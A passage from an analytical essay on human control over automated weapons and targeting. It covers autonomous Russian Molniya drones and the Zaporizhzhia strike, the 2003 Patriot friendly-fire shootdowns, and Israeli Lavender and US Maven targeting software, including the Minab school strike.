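In the final step, a person sets an area and one or more categories of object before launch, and the software attacks a matching object there. The drone no longer needs a link, so its builders can leave out the antenna. But it must find the area without satellite positioning, because jammers disrupt that too. It can do this with visual navigation, which compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Some Ukrainian long-range drones already used visual navigation by early 2025, according to CSIS, but the final approach of the Lyutyi, which Ukraine flies against Russian oil refineries, was still mainly manual.

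| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Who can abort, and until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with radio video | The pilot | The pilot, until the link fails, after which the drone will probably miss |
| Pilot with optical fibre | The pilot | The pilot, until impact, unless the fibre breaks |
| Lock on a marked target | The pilot | The pilot, until the link fails; then nobody |
| Software proposes targets | The pilot, from objects the software has highlighted | The pilot, until the link fails; then nobody |
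| Software chooses inside an area | The software, within limits that a person set before launch | Nobody after launch, if the drone has no link |

By April 2026 Bondar had concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, a drone called the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found computers powerful enough to run recognition software, but no communication equipment through which an operator could have controlled the drones. Observers also reported that V2Us flew through jamming, selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. The lack of communication equipment is the strongest evidence, because people watching from the ground can easily mistake a preset route for the drone choosing its own target.

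The same arrangement then appeared in the Molniya, a cheap winged drone. According to Bondar, civilian engineers and volunteers developed the original, and the Russian state financed and mass-produced it after it proved effective in battle. On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site. He said that the V2U had an identical arrangement, according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* ("This is a bad sign", 2026). He also predicted that navigation, target search and attack would all move towards full autonomy.

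Ukrainian units used interceptor drones to shoot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). Jammers have no effect on a drone without a radio link, so defenders have to destroy it physically. They may also have less warning, because conventional detectors rely on radio signals. Zakharchenko wrote on 3 July in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) that Russia had begun to deploy these drones on a large scale. Later reports still called the system experimental, so it is unclear how many Russia has used.

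### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July a Molniya flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to get round a nearby building, crashed into a wall and exploded. The blast killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

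The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told Kramer that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. They said that once the drone was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

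In wreckage from this attack and others in the city, investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone had flown in a group of about six and that none of them had transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian officials said that the module from the petrol station attack was unencrypted. It held pictures of the terrain, and its code showed which kinds of object the developers had trained the software to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

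Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out, however, that the photographs show modules from two other drones, which had failed to detonate, and that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia's confirmation therefore supports the claim about which kind of computer these Molniyas carried. The claim about what the module from the fatal attack contained relies on Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, though earlier wreckage with the same combination of parts makes their account more credible.

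The missing antennas and the radio silence almost rule out a pilot steering by radio, but on their own they would also fit a drone flying to preset coordinates. A Jetson doesn't prove that a drone selects targets, because the module can run navigation software alone. According to The Insider, Ukraine's military intelligence also found one in a new Russian cruise missile. The terrain pictures are evidence about navigation too, since they show how the drone could have found its way to the petrol station. Only the list of target categories is direct evidence about target selection, and it shows only what the software could do. A record of the object it had locked on to would show what it did in its last seconds, but the published accounts mention none. The point of impact doesn't help, since the drone hit a wall.

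The evidence is therefore strong that nobody could redirect or stop the drone after launch, and fairly strong that Russia meant its software to pick the object to hit. It is a reasonable guess that the drone was aiming for propane tanks. Bondar told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Bondar's April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so there may have been earlier, undocumented deaths.

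The label "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) fits the drone's flight after launch. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the same aircraft to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool". People programmed it to fly to a petrol station in a city. They fully controlled where it went, but not who would be there when it arrived. A pilot watching live video might have steered round the building, turned away on seeing people, or attacked anyway. Local air defence officials say that Russia has also aimed its autonomous drones at military recruitment centres, in tests that Ukraine dates back to May.

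### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine may have used fully autonomous attack drones in 2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported on 10 June that a test that year had involved drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers without a human deciding to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary published in August, discusses the same test and no new deaths.

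The claim comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. If it is true, software had selected and killed people months before CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield. The CSIS study was based on interviews and could easily have missed one small secret test. But a developer has reason to exaggerate how advanced the technology is, and no wreckage or video has emerged that would allow a check like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

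The Ukrainian government officially says it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and in UN talks it has supported resolutions that stress the human role. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine also prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of "target interception". Such a ban is hard to reconcile with the army's large purchases of drones with terminal guidance, unless it is narrower than this description suggests.

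Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had recently dismissed as defence minister, was more open. On 30 July he said that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot. He added that the drone was not yet in mass production, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026). Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those strikes. Fedorov's statement carries more weight than Kokhanovskyy's because Fedorov had just run the ministry, although he also named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector.

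The tests were consistent with what Fedorov had said in office. In dev.ua's *Fedorov*, he said the next step in the war was cheap drones that search for and destroy targets. In Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*, he said the ministry wanted to eventually have machine vision and AI on "100%" of front-line drones. Terminal guidance would meet that goal without full autonomy.

*Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) relays a report in The Atlantic that Ukraine had prepared such an operation and stopped in July 2026. Two anonymous sources said the drones could identify targets despite jamming, but a Ukrainian presidential official said the project had never existed.

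Fedorov's account is compatible with the official position only if testing a weapon doesn't count as fielding it. But the tests in Crimea were real strikes, so by that definition a government could use a weapon in combat for a long time and still truthfully say it had not adopted the weapon.

### The military case and the objections

Commanders want autonomy because it protects pilots, who have become prime targets, as well as because it resists jamming. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and Fedorov argues that robots should do the fighting wherever possible to save soldiers' lives. Autonomous drones would also require less training. Azhnyuk told Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter, that a fully autonomous drone "will be like a grenade", a weapon that any soldier with basic skills can use. If nobody has to guide each drone, the number an army can send at once depends on how many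 it can build and launch, and no longer on how many pilots it has.

Some experts also argue that such drones are safer for civilians, because software with a camera can assess a target before striking, while an artillery shell or an unguided bomb falls on whatever is there. The camera may save lives if the drone replaces a shell, but replacing a piloted drone removes a person who could have recognised a mistake. Fedorov says drones already cause about 95 percent of Russian casualties at the front, so in Ukraine an autonomous drone would more often replace a piloted one.

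The Red Cross and human rights groups oppose AI weapons that operate without a human involved in the decision. According to Kramer, they argue that such weapons in effect leave robots to interpret international law when deciding who or what is a legitimate target. Better image recognition would not fully answer this objection. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Software may correctly recognise a propane tank or a person, but judging whether an attack is lawful takes far more information. A commander can make some of these judgements in advance by choosing an area with no civilians, which is more realistic for a flight of a few minutes over trenches than for a city.

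It is also unclear who would be responsible for an unlawful attack. An article in Small Wars Journal lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as candidates. It predicts that violations will become harder to prove, because a drone without a link may leave no operator's log or video feed. In Zaporizhzhia, the module partly filled that gap because it was not encrypted. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to stop the enemy from copying it, and Russia could do the same. Investigators could then still see that a drone had no antenna, but not what its makers had trained it to attack.

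## Patriot air defence in 2003: automatic engagement under human supervision

Missile defence crews may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire, and engineers began automating parts of that decision decades ago. Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has a radar, several launchers and a control station with two operators. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably hit them all. They also shot down two allied jets, with people at the controls both times.

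### Little time and many tracks

According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell*, analysts at a Washington research institute proposed letting autonomous systems engage most incoming weapons at a range of 12 to 58 miles. A supersonic missile can cross that band in under a minute. Shorter-range defences have even less time. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems and finds that several short-range ones, in automatic mode, take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it.

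An attacker can also fire many missiles at once. Suppose an operator has one minute and needs 20 seconds to judge each track (the path of a single object on the radar), which is enough time for three tracks. If ten objects arrive together, a system that waits for consent lets seven through, while a system that fires unless the operator vetoes it will fire at seven objects nobody has checked. The veto system is better if all ten are missiles, but much worse if one is an airliner.

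To save time, Patriot's software also classifies each track as an aircraft or a type of missile, based on its flight path, its point of origin and whether it is following the airspace rules. It also uses IFF ("identification friend or foe"), an electronic challenge that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The operators see the result as a symbol on a screen. Because they start from the software's conclusion, they need another source of information to find a reason to doubt it.

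### What the operators can stop

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it (level 5 on the ten-level scale). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6). In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and other air defence systems for more than 35 years. He criticises the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few chances for an operator to influence an engagement while it is under way.

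One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a missile defence system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. Early studies found Patriot's engagement rules too "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

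That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. A ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to handle each step of the engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the automatic mode after the war. The evidence for that confidence was weak. Bode and Watts note that, according to official statistics, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put its success rate below 9 percent.

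### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, the software of a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and the Tornado did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Both men in the Tornado died instantly, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Ministry's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

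The classification criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. British investigators thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. But with narrower criteria, the software may miss a real missile that flies a little differently from the expected pattern.

The crew had little other information. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have sent a simpler, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft could answer, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

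The investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hesitating would therefore probably have saved the aircraft in semi-automatic mode, but would have made no difference in automatic mode. The crew had a strong reason not to wait, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been about to hit their radar. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to running Patriot automatically, but the Ministry of Defence describes a crew that decided to fire. If the ministry is right, having a human make the decision did not protect the Tornado.

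### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Three days later a Patriot battery locked its radar on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot received a warning of the lock, mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. Bode and Watts write that the attack destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports only that the fighter bombed a radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists no deaths in this incident and does not give how long the pilot had to respond. A pilot who waits to find out whose radar it is may be hit, so the pilot and the Patriot crews were under similar pressure to shoot first.

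After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the control software in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, a launch once again required a person's consent instead of going ahead unless someone vetoed it, but this arrangement failed on 2 April.

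A Patriot battery near Karbala in central Iraq reported an incoming missile to its command centre. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. People at both batteries and the command centre grew "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same missile, according to an investigation summary quoted in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026). Two Patriot missiles then shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

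According to Hawley, there was no Iraqi missile, and electromagnetic interference had created a false track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts the crew knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

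In Newdick's account, the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley's version is more convincing because it explains the mechanism and because he took part in the Army's later study of the shootdowns. But a log that recorded only the order and the launch would fit both versions, and an outsider would probably read it as a human decision to fire. The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because two radars confirm each other only if their errors are independent, and interference can affect both at once.

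Once a launcher had fired by itself, the officer had only the missile's flight time to notice the misunderstanding and abort. Neither Newdick nor Hawley gives that time in seconds. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to notice and abort. Hawley considered this hindsight, and US Central Command decided that no discipline was warranted.

### Training, trust and missing information

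In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the use of Patriot in automatic mode. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

His first explanation is that after 1991 the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews also learned to trust the system without question, so their automation bias came partly from their Army training.

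Like Bainbridge, Hawley argues that automation can increase the need for training, but the Army had been providing less. The nature of the work adds to the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study of the shootdowns, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

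He is less certain about the remedy. He recommends practice on difficult cases but writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision. *Patriot Wars* is a personal account and doesn't compare well-trained crews with poorly trained ones. It explains well why crews accepted the software's classifications, but doesn't estimate how many errors a better-trained crew would have caught.

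Even a better crew would have lacked information. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air defence systems did not share and match their tracks as commanders tended to assume, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules of engagement had not been robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

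These failures affect how much of the blame belongs to automation. The British investigators concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification, and that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise the aircraft as friendly. Either might have saved it, even with the same operators and software. The crew was the last safeguard, and most of the others had already failed by the time it had to decide.

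Even a very accurate classifier would have made some mistakes in that airspace. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties, but those two made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements. When friendly aircraft are thousands of times more common than missiles, a missile symbol can be unreliable even if the system almost never shoots at a friendly aircraft. An operator who knows only how rarely that happens may trust the symbol too much.

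Similar problems appeared at sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Tighter control after the shootdowns

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews then needed specific permission for each engagement. This was real consent, given by a headquarters outside the battery that did not depend on the battery's own screen. Changing who decided took only an order and no new technology.

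Patriot crews fired no more missiles in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so the new rule was not tested under attack. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to ask the Air Force for permission to engage a ballistic missile, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

The Army also added oversight to its chain of command for engagements, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and began teaching operators how to question the software's classification. According to Hawley, the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and it still reassigned people before they became proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, the same kinds of mistakes recurred, particularly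 when events departed from the script. The Army had thus tightened the rules on who may fire much more than it had improved the crews' ability to judge a track.

The British review recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors and for an operating procedure that gave Patriot crews more control over major actions.

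### How minimal control became acceptable

Bode and Watts see the Patriot shootdowns as part of a longer development. The armed forces of at least 89 countries use air defence systems, many of which can track and engage targets automatically. Manufacturers and armed forces added these functions gradually, often through software updates, and each step left the operator with less to do. Bode and Watts argue that decades of this practice created a norm, which nobody had to negotiate or even state, that a person who watches a screen and has a few seconds to object counts as in control. They fear that this norm will undercut efforts to write meaningful human control into international law.

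Bode (2025) restates the argument in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describing operators who have turned from active controllers into passive supervisors. Hawley's experience supports this. He writes that officials have accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement for "positive human control".

There is strong evidence that operators have less to do and very little time, but weaker evidence that states have accepted this as appropriate, because Bode and Watts infer it mainly from what states build and from the absence of a fundamental review. Their case studies are all disasters, so they can't show how often operators stopped a mistaken engagement. The Air Force's order in 2003 shows that a state can reject such an arrangement when its own aircraft are at risk. Bode and Watts acknowledge such changes but regard them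 as tactical, since armed forces kept adding automation.

More human judgement would not always have helped. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, though it added to the confusion by automatically changing the airliner's track number. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending, took it for a fighter and fired four minutes after it appeared on radar. The captain of another US warship, which had the same radar data but no Aegis system, judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft and held fire.

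Some defenders of automatic engagement argue that stopping fast missiles is a bounded task, unlike choosing targets in a city. They say the targets are machines that follow recognisable paths and are already attacking, so a person may need only a veto. Even Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, where operators who checked every engagement could be overwhelmed. The defenders' argument gets some support from an incident in January 2020, when an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. The crew reportedly mistook it for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them.

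But Patriot shot down the F/A-18 while performing this supposedly bounded task, after its software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. How bounded the task is depends on what else is in the sky. An unchecked launch from a warship far from air routes may endanger only the attacker, but over Iraq in 2003 there were thousands of friendly flights for every missile.

To veto an engagement, the operator also needs information other than the classification being checked. The French company Thales fitted one version of its Crotale short-range system with an infrared camera that shows the operator whether an object is, for example, a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The operator can then reject a target based on evidence that the radar symbol doesn't provide, though in automatic mode the Crotale takes only about six seconds to engage.

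## Targeting software in Gaza and the US military: human approval of machine-made lists

A Patriot operator has seconds to judge an object that is already in the air. Officers who plan air strikes mostly deal with people and buildings that will still be there in an hour, so they have longer to decide. But the Israeli and US militaries both use software that finds and ranks possible targets much faster than their staff can examine them. People still approve the strikes and fire the weapons, but the choice of whom or what to attack has shifted towards the software. Inspecting the aircraft or the bomb would not reveal this shift.

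On paper this is level 5 of the ten-level scale, because the software suggests a target and a person approves it. Whether the approval affects the outcome depends on what the person knows about the target beyond the software's suggestion, and on whether they have time to use that knowledge.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

The most detailed allegations come from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war said anonymously that a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that anyone above a threshold became a potential target, and that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

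A second system, Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), proposes buildings to bomb. An earlier +972 report said it did so "almost automatically", according to The Conversation. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a person marked by Lavender came home, often to their family.

The officers told Abraham that about two weeks into the war the army gave sweeping approval for using Lavender's lists. Before that, staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent belonged to people affiliated with Hamas, which is the source of the known error rate of about 10 percent. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were wrongly marked. If the sample was 400 names, the margin of error alone would put that number anywhere between about 2,600 and 4,800.

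The estimate also holds only for the threshold and the definition of a Hamas member used when staff drew the sample. One officer said the number of targets kept changing with the threshold, and that under a broader definition the software began to pick out police and civil defence workers. Whoever set the threshold therefore influenced far more outcomes than anyone reviewing a single name.

After the approval, officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name or ask why the software had chosen it. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. At that rate, reviewing the whole list would take

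37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours.

One person working eight-hour days could review all 37,000 names in 26 days. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published how many of the names reached a reviewer or how many led to a strike, but it shows how little human attention the described procedure required. The check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would always pass a man who shared a fighter's name or had acquired a fighter's old phone.

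Lack of time doesn't fully explain such short reviews. The officer described handling dozens of targets a day, but even 60 reviews of that length would take only 20 minutes. Spending an hour on every name would have required 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could complete in 37 days. That is slow for an army that wants to strike at once, but the army chose its staffing and pace without the pressure of an incoming missile. The same officer said he had "zero added value as a human", which comes close to defining nominal control.

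### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claim on the day the article appeared, saying that it does not use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). In a longer version of the statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. A few days later, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended Lavender as an aid to collecting and analysing information (UPI, 2024).

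The IDF and the officers agree that the database exists, that it combines intelligence about suspected fighters, and that a person approves each strike. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. These accounts can both be accurate, because a unit may spend only 20 seconds on the independent examination that the rules demand. The two sides do disagree about whether Lavender produced names that officers treated as targets. A database that ranks people by likely membership could easily supply such names, whatever its official description.

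No outsider has confirmed the 37,000 names, the error rate or the 20 seconds, or how many units worked this way and for how long. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Accounts from six officers are better evidence than an account from one, but the six may have served in the same few units. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. These flaws would matter even if every analyst followed the directives, unless the analysts had better data of their own.

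### Maven: 20 people instead of 2,000

The US equivalent is better documented because the Pentagon and the main contractor, the data company Palantir, readily publicize it. The Maven Smart System is a software platform that grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. The platform collects data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image recognition models draw a yellow box around a potential target. The user selects it, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user orders the strike from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

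The best-known productivity figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews with soldiers and contractors and observation of a development exercise. Using Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that many regard as the most efficient in US military history, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hope firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to accept or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to agree on each one.

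Human judgement may have fallen by much less than the hundredfold cut in staff, because much of the old work was clerical. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before such software, people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. The new cell of 20 could then do at most a third as much, so analytical effort may have fallen by as little as 67 percent, compared with 99 percent for staff. Cukor's percentages were probably rhetorical, and the comparison is between an exercise and a war. Probasco also gives no error rate for either cell, so readers cannot tell whether "matching performance" includes being right as often.

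CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but supports this with a description of the interface, in which users can validate the AI's labels. The available accuracy figures suggest that the labels need checking. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer models may do much better. But at those rates human analysts were more accurate than Maven, whereas Bainbridge's plant monitor has to check a computer that is better at the job. An analyst who looked at the picture could therefore improve the result, and approving labels without looking would forgo that improvement.

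There is little evidence from actual strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. Maven may not have caused the increase, since the pace and rules of a campaign also affect how many civilians die.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before. DefenseScoop put the total above 5,500 by 11 March, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, put it at 13,000 after a month. That averages about one target every three minutes over the month.

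These intervals don't measure review times, because many teams work in parallel and planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war. The totals also count only strikes and exclude rejected targets. They give some indication of the load on the system as a whole. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed, while the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

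Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI now did in seconds work that had taken hours or days. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he said humans are "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). Both assurances can be true without showing how much the human decision changes the outcome, which depends on what Cooper's staff did with the hours they saved.

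### The school in Minab

On the first day, at least two missiles hit an elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties. The United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and outsiders know about it mainly from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings.

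The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Satellite pictures had shown for years that the school had a playground and that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and at least one analyst had noticed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of the same Bloomberg investigation, says the analyst noticed in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main database.

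Erfan also reports that Maven helped cut the vetting of proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

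People familiar with the campaign blamed human error, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They have a point, since the record was wrong before Maven used it, and a slower staff working from the same record could have approved the same target. However long the approver had, the screen would have shown a military site. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check a recent satellite picture or a public map.

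But that argument doesn't entirely clear the software. If staff believed that Maven was checking for old data, they had less reason to check themselves. This is a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that matters little, because a human who agreed with a wrong record had no effect on where the missiles went.

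Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also refreshes planned targets more thoroughly before authorising a strike. Officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself, and it can't correct the main database. The new checks would probably have caught the error at Minab. But they also shift another part of the reviewer's job to software, and reviewers may come to trust a target more because the software hasn't flagged it.

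The AI inside the platform changes too. Anthropic's Claude provided Maven's language functions when the war began, and The New York Times (2026) reported that it helped to identify points of interest without directly creating targets. By October the Pentagon had replaced it, according to Palantir's chief technology officer (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). A new model makes different mistakes, so reviewers' knowledge of the old one's weak spots may no longer help them.

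### Experiments on people who review machine advice

Neither military has published a test of how many wrong targets its reviewers catch. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other people.

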